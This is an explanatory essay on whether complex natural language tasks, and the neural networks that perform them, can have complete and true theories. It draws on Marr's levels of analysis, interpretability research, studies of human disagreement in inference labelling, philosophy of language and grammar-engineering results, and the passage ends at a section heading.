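# Whether complete theories of complex natural language tasks are achievable

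## What would a complete and true theory of a language task be?

A language task is a mapping from linguistic inputs to acceptable outputs. Examples include answering a question, translating a contract, summarizing a news report, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and holding a conversation. People use language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for language tasks. A language model is a neural network, a large set of connected units that do simple arithmetic, which developers train to predict text.

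Nobody programs a language model to do these things step by step. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes how researchers begin with random values for the model's parameters, the billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The model then predicts the next word in a snippet of text, trillions of times, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions. The trained model can summarise a report even though nobody has written down how.

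*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a critical 2025 essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott in AI Frontiers, describes mechanistic interpretability as a field that looks for the neurons and circuits (parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour) responsible for a given task. People disagree about whether this work, or linguistics, could ever produce a full theory of a task like summarising, partly because they mean different things by "a theory".

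### What the theory is about

A theory of summarising news reports might be a theory of the task, which would specify which summaries are acceptable for which reports. It might instead be a theory of the human ability, which would describe what readers and editors know and what goes on in them when they summarise. Or it might be a theory of one particular network, which would describe how that network computes a summary from a report.

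Even for a trivial task, a complete theory of the task may not predict how a network performs it. The theory of counting the letters in a list can be stated in one line. Yet *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave the right count 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and only 17% of the time when it was 29, probably because "30" appears more often in ordinary text. The theory of counting doesn't predict this gap, since a person who can count to 30 can count to 29. The gap is a fact about the network, and researchers expected something like it because they had thought about what training rewards. The example still holds if later models show different percentages.

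A theory of the human ability also cannot replace a theory of the network. The two may work differently, and science lacks a mechanistic account of how people write, too, as a footnote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out.

The usual tool for keeping these questions apart comes from David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines. In his book *Vision* (1982) he separated three levels at which one can analyse anything that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves, and why. At the algorithmic level the question is by what procedure, and with what internal representations, the system solves it. The implementation level concerns the physical stuff that carries the procedure out. (An earlier working paper, Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*,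 had four levels, so the number is partly a matter of convenience.)

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the example of the Fourier transform, a mathematical operation that splits a signal into waves. There is one theory of what the transform is but several algorithms for computing it. Some run serially on a digital computer and others use beams of light, and the choice among them depends on the hardware. Hardware can also change on its own. For example, a teaching page from UMass Boston (2020) mentions a tic-tac-toe computer that Daniel Hillis built entirely out of Tinker Toys, a children's construction set.

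A theory of the task belongs only at the computational level, since it covers what any system must get right, whatever the system is made of. The human ability and the network each have all three levels. Marr treated Noam Chomsky's notion of competence, what speakers know about their grammar as opposed to how they process a sentence, as a computational-level theory of a human ability. Two systems can agree at this level and differ below it. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report that several linguists among their critics made this argument in a recent exchange over language models, saying that a model's match with human behaviour at the computational level does not by itself show what procedure humans use.

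Two complications arise when the system is a language model. First, training strictly shapes the network to predict the next word, which is where Ku and colleagues start their computational-level analysis. The network turns out to summarise as well, and the trouble with 29 reflects the difference between the two tasks. Second, researchers disagree about which level circuits belong to. Ku and colleagues place them at the implementation level, by analogy with circuits in the brain. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use "implementation" to mean matrix multiplications on computer chips. People already have an essentially complete formal understanding of these, so the important work left is at the algorithmic level. The second division is more helpful here because it puts the account of the procedure, which people lack,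 on a different level from what they already know.

### Complete, true and useful

A theory is complete if it is short enough for people to grasp and settles every case in its domain without leaving a remainder. A theory is true if its claims about its subject are correct, including its claims about the hidden parts; fitting the observations is not enough. (The word "complete" has had other uses in the field. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) asks for systems whose explanations are complete in the sense that the systems can defend their actions, answer questions and undergo an audit.)

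A theory can be complete without being true. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so nine plus five is two on a twelve-hour clock. A person might do such sums with simple carries. Sharkey and colleagues recount that a small network of the type used for language models learned to do them with a Fourier transform, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect. Suppose we theorize instead that the network adds the numbers and carries. If the network gets every sum right, this short theory predicts all of its answers but is wrong about how it computes them. The theory is still correct as a theory of the task, so whether it is true depends on whether it is about the task or the network.

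It is easier to write a theory that is true but incomplete. For the task of summarizing a report, "An acceptable summary does not contradict the report" is roughly true, but it leaves almost every interesting choice undetermined.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the difference between an explanation that fits a network and one that is true of it. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network. Networks compute in layers, and each layer produces a set of intermediate numbers, called its activations. An explanation is explanatorily faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that the activations it implies closely match the network's at every layer. The theory about carrying is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. Truth in this sense is a matter of degree, because the activations can match more or less closely.

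A useful theory is one that people judge by how well it helps them explain, predict or control a system, where control means intervening on the system to change its behaviour in an intended way. Such a theory may be partial or even false. Marr discusses an example from the study of vision, Bela Julesz's proposal that people can tell two textured regions apart only if the regions differ in certain simple statistics of their light and dark points. The proposal is concise and predicts many cases, but Julesz later found patterns that differ in those statistics and that people still cannot tell apart. Marr warned that the true explanation might be of a quite different kind, no matter how often the theory predicted correctly.

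### The description that always exists

If the definition didn't require a theory to be "short enough for people to grasp", the question would already be settled, at least for networks. When a network *f* turns an input *x* into an output *y*, one can list every multiplication and addition along the way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*. A single trace covers only one input, but the parameters and the rules of arithmetic generate the trace for any input. Anyone who has the parameters can therefore produce a true description of the network that determines its output for every input.

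Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the trace a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Reading a billion parameters at one per second would take more than thirty years. The greater obstacle is that people can mentally simulate a model with only a handful of interacting parts, according to the studies that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws on, so an explanation can be correct and still give no insight. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow had proposed that an account of what each nerve cell does, and of how other cells influence it, is complete enough for understanding the nervous system. Marr replied, in a passage of *Vision* quoted in The Information Philosopher's *David Marr*, that this leaves out the computational level. His objection also applies to the trace, which determines which summary the network will produce but has no bearing on whether the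 summary is any good.

People disagree, then, about whether a theory exists that is true, settles every case and is short enough for a person to grasp. How short it has to be is not entirely clear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the length of a graspable explanation should grow more slowly than the number of parameters, and should not depend on the number of inputs. This limit is generous, since a description whose length grew with the square root of the number of parameters would meet it but still have about a million items for a model with a trillion parameters.

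In the same paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that people can understand such systems the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems; in its weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that either form is true and leave that to later work. Even the strong form covers only what is important, and the weak form covers only most of that. A theory that covered most of the important behaviour would be a great achievement, but it would leave some behaviour unexplained.

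### From tic-tac-toe to the news report

Some tasks have a complete and true theory. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe takes a few rules, in order of priority: completing a line, blocking the opponent's line, setting up two threats at once, stopping the opponent from doing so, and otherwise taking the centre, then the corner opposite the opponent's, then any corner, then a side. There are only a few thousand legal positions, so a computer can check the rules against all of them. The same rules apply whether the player is Hillis's wooden machine or a child with a pencil.

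Suppose the task is to summarise a report that a town council has voted to close a library. The summary should be shorter than the report, be accurate, and give the main point. These rules look as simple as those of tic-tac-toe, but they are harder to apply, because the main point could be the vote, the budget gap behind it, or the promise that the mayor broke. A resident and an accountant might choose differently, and two good summaries might have hardly any phrases in common. "Give the main point" states the goal without saying how to reach it. Similarly, in Marr's example, "take the opponent's king" defines the goal of chess but hardly characterises the problem of playing it.

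Understanding how two short sentences are connected can take a lot of knowledge. In Marr's example, a fly buzzes irritatingly on a window-pane, and John picks up the newspaper. Readers immediately infer that John means to harm the fly. They would be less sure if he had picked up the telephone. The inference depends on knowing that a newspaper is light, flexible and broad enough to squash an insect against glass. If the text had then said that John sat down to read, a different fact about newspapers would have mattered. A theory of summarising would have to cover all such inferences or find a principle that makes listing them unnecessary.

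Marr said that a problem has a Type 1 theory when someone can state cleanly what a system must compute and why, apart from any procedure for computing it. He thought that other problems might have only a Type 2 theory, in which many processes act at once and their interaction is "its own simplest description". His leading candidate was protein folding, where many influences act on the chain and any of them may be decisive at some moment. He allowed for a spectrum between the two types, and he suspected that the grammar of natural language might lie towards the Type 2 end. Neural networks now predict protein structures well, but Sharkey and colleagues still list what people might learn about folding from those networks as an open question. We would expect this if folding has only a Type 2 theory, but also if the networks contain a Type 1 theory that nobody has found yet.

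### The sceptical claim and the competing view

Sceptics claim that complex language tasks have no complete and true theory that a person could write down and grasp. Futrell and Mahowald, who reject this claim, quote two versions of it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it may be intractable to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Hinton's remark is about a task and theirs is about a network, so either could be right without the other. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) gives a more philosophical version, in which the rule for applying a word exists only in the word's use, so knowing a machine's parameters will not show exactly how it uses the word. Others argue that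 some behaviour may have no description much shorter than itself.

The competing view is that understanding AI systems requires only theories that are useful for explanation, prediction and control. Sharkey and colleagues define the field's goal in a similar way. They say that understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Anyone who could predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs from a theory they could hold in mind would have a nearly complete theory. But either ability is enough under this definition, so a researcher who can use such knowledge to reliably remove one bad habit from a model also understands something. Some philosophers of science defend incomplete theories for reasons unrelated to AI.

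The competing view takes two forms. In the first, a complete theory exists but nobody needs it, just as a doctor can treat a fever without a full account of the immune system, even if one exists. This position can draw on Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who hold that a trained network contains a definite explanation of its own behaviour, and that how precisely one should extract it depends on whether one wants to steer the model roughly or to guarantee its safety. In the second form, no complete theory exists, so usefulness is the only standard left. Sarkar comes close to this in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, where he argues that explanation may never catch up with complexity, that models can be useful even when model and explanation are both incorrect, and that this matters less than it seems. Marr had earlier argued that the only possible virtue of a Type 2 theory may be that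 it works, so it is interesting only if it does.

The two forms are open to different objections. The view that a complete theory exists but is unnecessary would fail if some purpose, such as guaranteeing that a model will never do a certain thing, turned out to require one. A single complete and true theory would refute the view that none exists. That second view is harder to prove than to refute because, as Marr observed, failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that there isn't one. Hinton's argument has this difficulty, although decades of failure by capable people are surely some evidence. On the optimistic side, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and ought to be easier to understand than the living things that biologists study undaunted. This gives researchers access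 to every detail of the network, which the trace already gave them, but it does not show that those details can be captured in a short theory.

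## Do language tasks have right answers that a theory could capture?

A complete theory of a language task specifies which outputs are acceptable for each input. This is possible only if there are facts about what is acceptable, and language tasks vary widely in how far such facts exist.

### From agreement to conversation

English subject-verb agreement is about as well defined as language tasks get. The verb takes its number from the main noun of the subject, so "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" is right and "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" is wrong, even though "cabinet" stands next to the verb. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes how linguists use such pairs to test a language model, by comparing the probabilities it gives to "are" and "is". GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, preferred the right form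 in all but a few of the paper's examples. People produce the right form in such sentences only about 85% of the time, but nobody concludes that the rule is wrong, because people who slip usually accept the correction. Some cases are doubtful, such as "the committee is" and "the committee are", but a grammar can list them.

Natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, is less well defined. A person reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" otherwise. In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. This definition is exact, but it assumes that words have the same meaning in every context. People who build language systems have mostly used a looser definition,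 in which a hypothesis follows if a typical reader would infer that it is most likely true, so the right answer depends on what readers infer.

For sentiment, such as whether a message is angry or a review is favourable, the right answer may be little more than how readers react. People may label the same item differently, and *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) describes how research on this label variation has challenged the assumption of a single objective truth in subjective areas such as hate speech. Choosing the label by majority vote treats the majority's perspective as the truth.

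Summarising leaves still more open, as with the library report, and in open-ended conversation even the purpose may be unsettled. If someone tells a friend "I've quit my job", the friend might offer congratulations or ask what happened. Either could be right, depending on things neither has said.

### How much people disagree about inference

Inference is a good test case because it has only three labels and researchers have measured disagreement about it closely. If people disagreed only out of carelessness, averaging enough of their answers would reveal the true one. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether carelessness explains the disagreement. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker used a slider to rate how likely the second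 sentence was to be true, given the first. After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few ratings, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which is what we'd expect if there is one true answer that people miss by varying amounts. The other could use several bell curves, one for each camp of opinion. For most pairs, the single curve predicted the ten held-out ratings just as well. But in 20% of pairs there was a second camp with more than a fifth of the weight, and where the extra curves made a difference, they usually improved the predictions. Some of these disagreements were about what one word implies, such as whether swatting something has to be forceful, or whether something a person "confesses" has to be true.

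Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters single words, whole sentences or a full paragraph, and found that ratings varied more when raters had more context. The variance was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one case, raters mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, they split into a larger group who thought that it did not and a smaller group who still thought it might. Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could increase the variance without any real disagreement, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski consider this experiment exploratory. Still, it provides no evidence that more context would resolve disagreements between raters.

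Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, or 464,500 in total. About two thirds of the items in their dataset, ChaosNLI, come from SNLI and MNLI, two standard benchmarks (sets of test items with an answer key) for inference. From these benchmarks, the researchers chose items on which only three of the original five labellers had agreed. The other items come from a benchmark in which people choose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

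In one SNLI item, a person is gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and labellers had to decide whether it follows that the person is falling to safety. Fifty said that it does and fifty chose "neutral". In another, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones. Three of the original five labellers thought it followed that she was listening to music, so the answer key had "entailment", but 93 of the 100 new labellers chose "neutral". The majority label changed for about 25% of the relabelled SNLI items and 32% of the relabelled MNLI items. These figures are high because of how the researchers selected the items; as a share of all the items in the benchmark sections they drew from, the changes come to about 4% and 5%.

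Carelessness probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Nie and colleagues mixed in items on which almost everyone agrees, and blocked workers who got too many of them wrong. They also had a separate group of 100 people label 200 items from each of the three benchmarks. On a scale from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap), the average distances between the two groups' answers were between 0.04 and 0.07, so the split on a typical item is fairly stable from one group of people to another. The best language models of the time were more than 0.2 away from people on every benchmark. On the MNLI items, none of them did better than giving all three labels equal probability.

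Those models, which included BERT and RoBERTa, chose the majority label about 90% of the time where people agreed most and about 50% of the time where they agreed least. Most of the remaining errors on these benchmarks were therefore on items without a clear answer, and Nie and colleagues questioned whether it was worth trying to improve on those items. A model that matched the answer key on the headphones item would have disagreed with 93 of 100 people.

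Today's models are far more capable, but they still only partly match human disagreement. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites recent work that found partial alignment between language models' labels and patterns of human disagreement, which varied by model. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) found that each of the models it compared, all of which take both text and images, was closer to the spread of human answers when the premise was a text than when it was a picture. For emotion, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports the main result in its title.

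### Would predicting the disagreement make a theory complete?

Suppose 55% of people say a sentence follows from the premise, 40% say it is unclear, and 5% say it contradicts the premise. A theory that names one label for this item can match at most 55% of their answers. Over many items, the limit for such a theory is the average share of people who chose the most common label. For the parachute and the headphones together, it is (50 + 93) / 2 = 71.5%. A theory that predicts the percentages has no such limit and could be exactly right about every item. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, as well as Nie and colleagues, recommend judging models by how well they predict these percentages.

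*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes between recovering a hidden true label from error-prone labellers and matching a specified distribution of human answers. If the aim is to match the distribution, the theory is about what certain people say when asked, rather than what follows from what, and it has to specify who these people are. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, for example, recruited raters only in five English-speaking countries, and a theory that was exact for those raters might be wrong about people elsewhere. The instructions and the amount of context matter too, so a complete theory would have to take them as input along with the population.

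It is also hard to check whether such a theory is exact. If the true share is 55%, a random sample of 100 people will typically be off by about five percentage points, which is too much to reliably distinguish 55% from 50%. Reducing the error to half a point would take about 10,000 people per item. This limits what anyone can know about the theory, but the theory could still be correct.

A theory could predict the percentages correctly and still be wrong about the human ability. The 55-40-5 split could arise because people hold firm but different views, or because everyone is unsure and picks an answer at random with those probabilities. A theory that predicts only the percentages is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, one could ask the same people again after they had forgotten their first answers. People with firm views would all repeat themselves, while someone who was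 guessing would give the same answer twice with probability 0.55² + 0.40² + 0.05², or about 47%.

When a task has only three labels, a theory could in principle be complete by predicting the distribution of people's answers. Their disagreement is regular enough for a theory to describe, though nobody knows whether the description could be short. Summaries are harder. Two numbers give the split on an inference item, but there is no list of possible summaries to assign percentages to, and a hundred people asked to summarise the library report would probably write a hundred different texts. People could instead rate summaries as acceptable or not, but the theory would then have to predict the ratings of every possible summary of every possible report.

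Another option is to stipulate the answers. When researchers first proposed the inference task, some wanted a precise definition that separated strict entailment from looser kinds of inference and limited how much world knowledge could count. Others replied that the task should be natural for untrained people and include whatever inferences people make in practice. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe this as a choice between a precise task that may be impractical and a natural one that may be ill-defined. If an authority rules that swatting is always forceful, the theory can be complete on that point, but only for the task as the authority defined it, since people do sometimes swat flies gently.

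### Davidson on malapropisms

A theory that predicts how people interpret sentences seems to need something stable that they bring to each sentence, such as a shared vocabulary and grammar. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in his essay "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986) that communication does not depend on such a stable, shared system. The title comes from Mrs Malaprop in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, who says it when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets". Audiences understand her immediately, although no dictionary defines "epitaph" as "epithet".

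Davidson explained this with two kinds of theory, where a theory is a systematic way of assigning meanings to someone's words. A hearer's prior theory is how she is prepared to interpret the speaker before he speaks, and her passing theory is how she interprets him on this occasion. The speaker has his own expectation of how she is prepared to interpret him, and he intends her to interpret him in a particular way this time. If she interprets him as he intends, they have communicated, whether or not they started with the same expectations. So they only have to share the passing theory. But nobody learns the passing theory in advance, since it fits one speaker on one occasion and may never be useful again.

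Davidson argued that what people need to share in order to communicate is not something they learn in advance. He concluded that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is what philosophers and linguists had commonly supposed, something that speakers both learn in advance and share, and that lets them communicate. He also held that no strict rules lead from a prior theory (how a listener is prepared to interpret a speaker) to a passing theory (how the listener actually interprets the utterance). He compared the process to thinking up a new scientific theory to fit new data, for which there are rough maxims but no method. If he is right, adding "epitaph can mean epithet" to a theory of interpretation accounts for that one misuse but not for new ones.

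Michael Dummett replied that we need the idea of a common language even to describe the example, because Mrs Malaprop has made a mistake and there must be something she is mistaken about. The audience also relies on standard English to work out what she means, since they have to know the word "epithet" and notice that "epitaph" sounds like it. This seems right, but Davidson could agree that knowing standard English helps enormously and still say that it isn't enough to understand her.

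A better reply is that there might be a theory of how hearers get from one interpretation to the next. For instance, a hearer might choose the meaning that best combines how plausible it is that the speaker would want to convey it with how likely he would be to use these words to do so. In symbols, P(meaning | words) is proportional to P(words | meaning) × P(meaning). This short formula handles Mrs Malaprop without a special rule. But P(meaning) depends on everything the hearer knows about the speaker and the world, including facts like the ones about newspapers and flies. If this reply works, Davidson has not shown that a theory of interpretation is impossible, but he has given a good reason to think that most of its content would fall outside what we'd call the rules of the language.

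### Wittgenstein on following a rule

Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules applies even to tasks on which everyone agrees. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. His examples were all below 1000, so they fit "add two up to 1000 and four after that" just as well as "add two". The teacher can state the rule in words, but the pupil then has to interpret the words. A second rule for interpreting the first would also need interpreting, so rules alone never determine what to do next. Wittgenstein answered that at some point people act as they have learned to, in a community whose members correct each other.

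*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* applies this to neural networks. Developers trained networks on examples because writing down the rules for using words was not feasible. Training is like pointing at things and naming them, and pointing is always ambiguous. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or its posture. Similarly, a system that learns the word "wolf" from photographs in which every wolf is standing in snow may call snowy landscapes wolves. The article concludes that it is hopeless to look for the rule by which a network calls one thing a cat and another a dog, and that we can have only partial interpretations, though these are still useful.

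One problem with this argument against complete theories of language tasks is that it would also rule out complete theories of much simpler tasks. Wittgenstein's own example was adding two, which has as complete a theory as anything does. If the regress of interpretations does not prevent a complete theory of addition or tic-tac-toe, it can't be the reason summarisation lacks one. Wittgenstein also remarked that we can't tabulate strict rules for the use of words, which would distinguish summarising from adding. But this is a separate claim that needs evidence about words, and the regress provides none.

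A network that learned from examples may still contain a rule that researchers can find. The small network that did modular addition learned from examples, and researchers found its rule. Even the wolf example supports this, because one word, "snow", describes what the system was responding to.

Saul Kripke, who developed the argument in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, held that appealing to machines does not answer it. Any real machine is finite and can break down, so its behaviour alone does not determine whether it is adding badly or correctly computing something slightly different from addition. This is a real problem for the claim that a network is "adding" or "summarising". It is less of a problem for predictions of the network's output, which can be right whatever we call the activity.

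### Chomsky on saying something appropriate

Chomsky argued that circumstances don't determine what people say. In a 1959 review of a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, he pointed out that a person looking at a painting might say "Dutch", but might equally say that it clashes with the wallpaper or is hanging too low. Yet remarks aren't random. People usually say things that suit the situation and that others recognise as suitable, even in sentences they have never heard before. Chomsky called this ability the creative aspect of language use. A theory that predicted speech from circumstances would have to explain how speech can suit the circumstances without being determined by them.

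Chomsky thought that the human ability to use language creatively would probably always remain beyond science. Sripada, McInnerney and Lewis (2026), in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, quote his view that we are "as far today as Descartes was three centuries ago" from understanding it.

This pessimism applies most directly to theories of the speaker. A theory of conversation as a task doesn't have to predict which reply a person will choose. It only has to determine which replies would be acceptable, and both "Dutch" and "it's hanging too low" can be. But the theory would have to define what makes a remark appropriate, and Chomsky takes for granted that people can recognise this.

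Sripada and colleagues think language models reopen the question. People built these systems, which produce new and mostly appropriate sentences, and in some tests people could not reliably tell them from human conversation partners. Sripada and colleagues suggest four mechanisms that might explain this. Models have an enormous number of internal features, which let them distinguish fine shades of meaning and context. A mechanism called attention picks out the parts of the context that matter. Generating text one piece at a time lets a model build sentences nobody has written before. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, steers it towards replies that suit the situation. Futrell and Mahowald agree that models may make the problem more tractable, and suspect linguists neglected it partly because their methods were too weak.

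A defender of Chomsky could say that a language model's reply is tied to its prompt in a way that human speech is not. A model computes probabilities from the prompt and then usually draws the next word at random according to them. The reply therefore fits the prompt without being fully determined by it, but a random draw isn't what Chomsky meant by freedom. People also start conversations, change the subject and stay silent for reasons of their own. Resnik (2026), another commentator, accepts language models as research tools but thinks calling them cognitive models overstates the case. Sripada and colleagues themselves mention that models often have trouble with irony and indirect requests.

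Even so, the existence of language models weakens the claim that appropriate speech must remain a mystery, because at least one kind of physical system produces something close to it and people can examine that system's internals. But language models are much less encouraging for anyone who wants a complete theory. According to Sripada and colleagues, the ability emerges only at scale, and even relatively small models contain millions of features. They argue that earlier language-generating systems were bound to fall short because their resources were too limited. If language models succeed because of their scale, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp may have to leave out much of what makes them succeed.

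### A vague task can have a definite network

Whether a task is vague is a separate question from whether it has a theory. "Bald" is vague, but we have a short and fairly good theory of it, on which people are bald if they have little or no hair on their heads and some people are borderline cases. Perfect play in chess is not vague, because the rules determine which moves are best in every position, yet nobody has a short theory that picks out those moves.

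A network's behaviour also remains definite when the task is vague. When a network labels the parachute item, it computes a probability for each of the three labels, and it will compute the same probabilities again if its parameters and arithmetic stay the same. It might give "entailment" 90% even though people are evenly split. Researchers can trace how it arrived at that number, since only the computation their tools require limits what they can observe and change inside a network, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. People's disagreement about the parachute makes it unclear whether 90% is a good answer, but not why the network gave it, so someone who thinks that networks have no complete theory needs a different argument.

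## How much of language do explicit theories describe, and can a trained model stand in for them?

Another argument against complete theories is that past attempts have fallen short. People have written grammars for more than two thousand years, and nobody has finished one for a living language. Engineers later wrote rules for processing text, but language models outperformed those rules. Whether this is evidence against a complete theory depends on how the written theories fall short.

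### How grammars leak

In *Language* (1921), the linguist Edward Sapir observed that no language is perfectly consistent and added, "All grammars leak." One of his examples was the English plural, which takes different forms in "books", "oxen", "sheep" and "geese" for no reason that a speaker today could give. Sapir thought languages tend towards economy, because people find it convenient to express similar ideas in similar ways, but never become completely regular.

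Exceptions of this kind don't rule out a complete theory, since a grammar can list the irregular plurals. The linguist Charles Hockett at first welcomed Chomsky's early work, which treats a grammar as an exact system, but in *The State of the Art* (1968) he argued for the more radical view that languages are ill-defined. He called a system well-defined if some exact procedure settles what belongs to it, as the rules of chess settle which moves are legal. If English is ill-defined, a grammar has no exact set of English sentences to describe, and nobody could ever finish listing the exceptions.

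If Sapir's kind of leak is the only kind, linguists should eventually stop finding new rules as they look at more text. Krotov, Hepple and colleagues tested this in *Compacting the Penn Treebank Grammar* (1998). The Penn Treebank is a collection of English text in which people marked the phrases in each sentence, and the researchers took their rules from these markings. For example, "the dog and the cat" gives the rule that a noun phrase can consist of a determiner, a noun, a conjunction, another determiner and another noun.

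The number of rules kept growing even after more than a million words, reaching 17,529, instead of leveling off as they had hoped. It grew with the square root of the amount of text, so four times as much text gives twice as many rules. At a million words, a new rule would appear about once every 110 words. At a hundred million words, the grammar would have about 175,000 rules, and a new one would still appear about once every 1,100 words.

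Krotov and colleagues suspected that this apparent support for Hockett came from the way the text was annotated. Annotators tend to leave out brackets where they are unsure of the structure, which produces long, flat rules that combine several shorter ones. For example, a grammar doesn't need a separate rule for "the dog and the cat" if it already allows "the dog" as a noun phrase and allows "and" to join two noun phrases. The researchers deleted every rule that the remaining rules could reproduce. Only 1,667 were left, and the size of this compacted grammar seemed to approach a limit as they added text.

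The compacted grammar analysed sentences much less accurately than the full grammar. It found 31% of the phrases that the annotators had marked, compared with 71% for the full grammar, and 19% of the phrases it proposed were right, compared with 78%. Some of the deleted rules were needed for correct analyses. In "she saw the man with a telescope", "with a telescope" may describe how she saw the man or which man she saw. A grammar that drops the flat rule for "saw", "the man" and "with a telescope" can only attach the last phrase to "the man". When the researchers kept a flat rule wherever it gave the more probable analysis, and dropped rules that occurred only once, they could still remove 58% of the rules without significantly changing performance.

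So the endless growth is partly an artefact of how people annotated the text, but the small grammar that stopped growing was not a good theory of English. It covered everything that the large one did, because deleting redundant rules never makes a sentence impossible to analyse. But coverage alone is easy to achieve, since a grammar that lets any word follow any other covers all of English without explaining any of it.

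The English Resource Grammar is a more serious attempt. Linguists write its rules by hand in a form that a computer can run, and *Implementing a theory at scale* (Flickinger, 2024) describes thirty years of steadily extending it. The grammar began as part of a speech translation system that only had to handle fairly short sentences. It now typically gives a complete analysis, including how the words combine into a meaning, for 85 to 95% of the sentences in standard collections of newspaper text, Wikipedia articles and biomedical papers. When it fails on a sentence, the engineers consult the literature, their own intuitions or a colleague, and then extend the grammar.

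A grammar can analyse a sentence without producing the intended analysis. People who check the output pick the right analysis, and sometimes record that none is right. Small gaps also add up over a text. If failures are independent, a grammar that handles 90% of sentences will handle all of a twenty-sentence news report only about 12% of the time. Handling 90% is still a remarkable achievement for explicit rules. *Spanish Resource Grammar version 2023* (Zamaraeva, Allegue and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2024) describes grammars of this type as complex sets of hypotheses about syntax, which researchers can test against real text. But even a grammar that analysed every sentence correctly would do very little of the work of summarising the report.

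### What linguistic theory explains well

Reflexive pronouns such as "herself" are a good example of what linguists can explain. English speakers accept "I think she loves herself" but reject "I love herself" and "I think she loves myself", though most couldn't say why.

Chomsky's Principle A, proposed in 1981, explains where reflexives such as "herself" can appear. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) gives a simplified version. A reflexive must refer to the same thing as another noun or pronoun in the sentence, and that noun or pronoun must be the closest eligible one. "I love herself" is bad because "herself" has nothing to refer to. "I think she loves myself" is bad because "she" is closer to "myself" than "I" is, but doesn't match it.

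"Closest" here means closest in the sentence's structure, not in word order. In "the sister of the boys hurt herself", the noun nearest to the reflexive is "boys", so a rule based on word distance would wrongly predict "themselves". A rule that always picked the first noun would get this sentence right but fail on "the boys' sister hurt herself". Principle A handles both because "sister" is the main noun of the subject in each, and "boys" is only part of a phrase inside that subject.

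The same ingredients (hierarchical structure, locality, and features such as person, number and gender) also explain why verbs agree with their subjects. These few ingredients account for an unlimited number of sentences and rule out many conceivable languages. For example, Kodner and colleagues don't expect anyone to find a language in which the verb agrees with whichever noun comes third.

Researchers also need the theory to test language models properly. BLiMP is a widely used set of test pairs like the one about the keys to the cabinet. Kodner and colleagues found that the rule "agree with the first noun" gives the right answer on all of its subject-verb agreement pairs and on one of its reflexive sets, on which GPT-2 had scored 100%. Someone who knows that structure matters knows to add sentences where this rule fails, such as the one about the boys' sister.

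But Principle A has exceptions too. Many people accept "physicists like myself rarely agree", even though it has no "I" for "myself" to refer to. Linguists have proposed ways to handle such cases, but each one makes the theory longer.

### If there were rules, would someone have found them?

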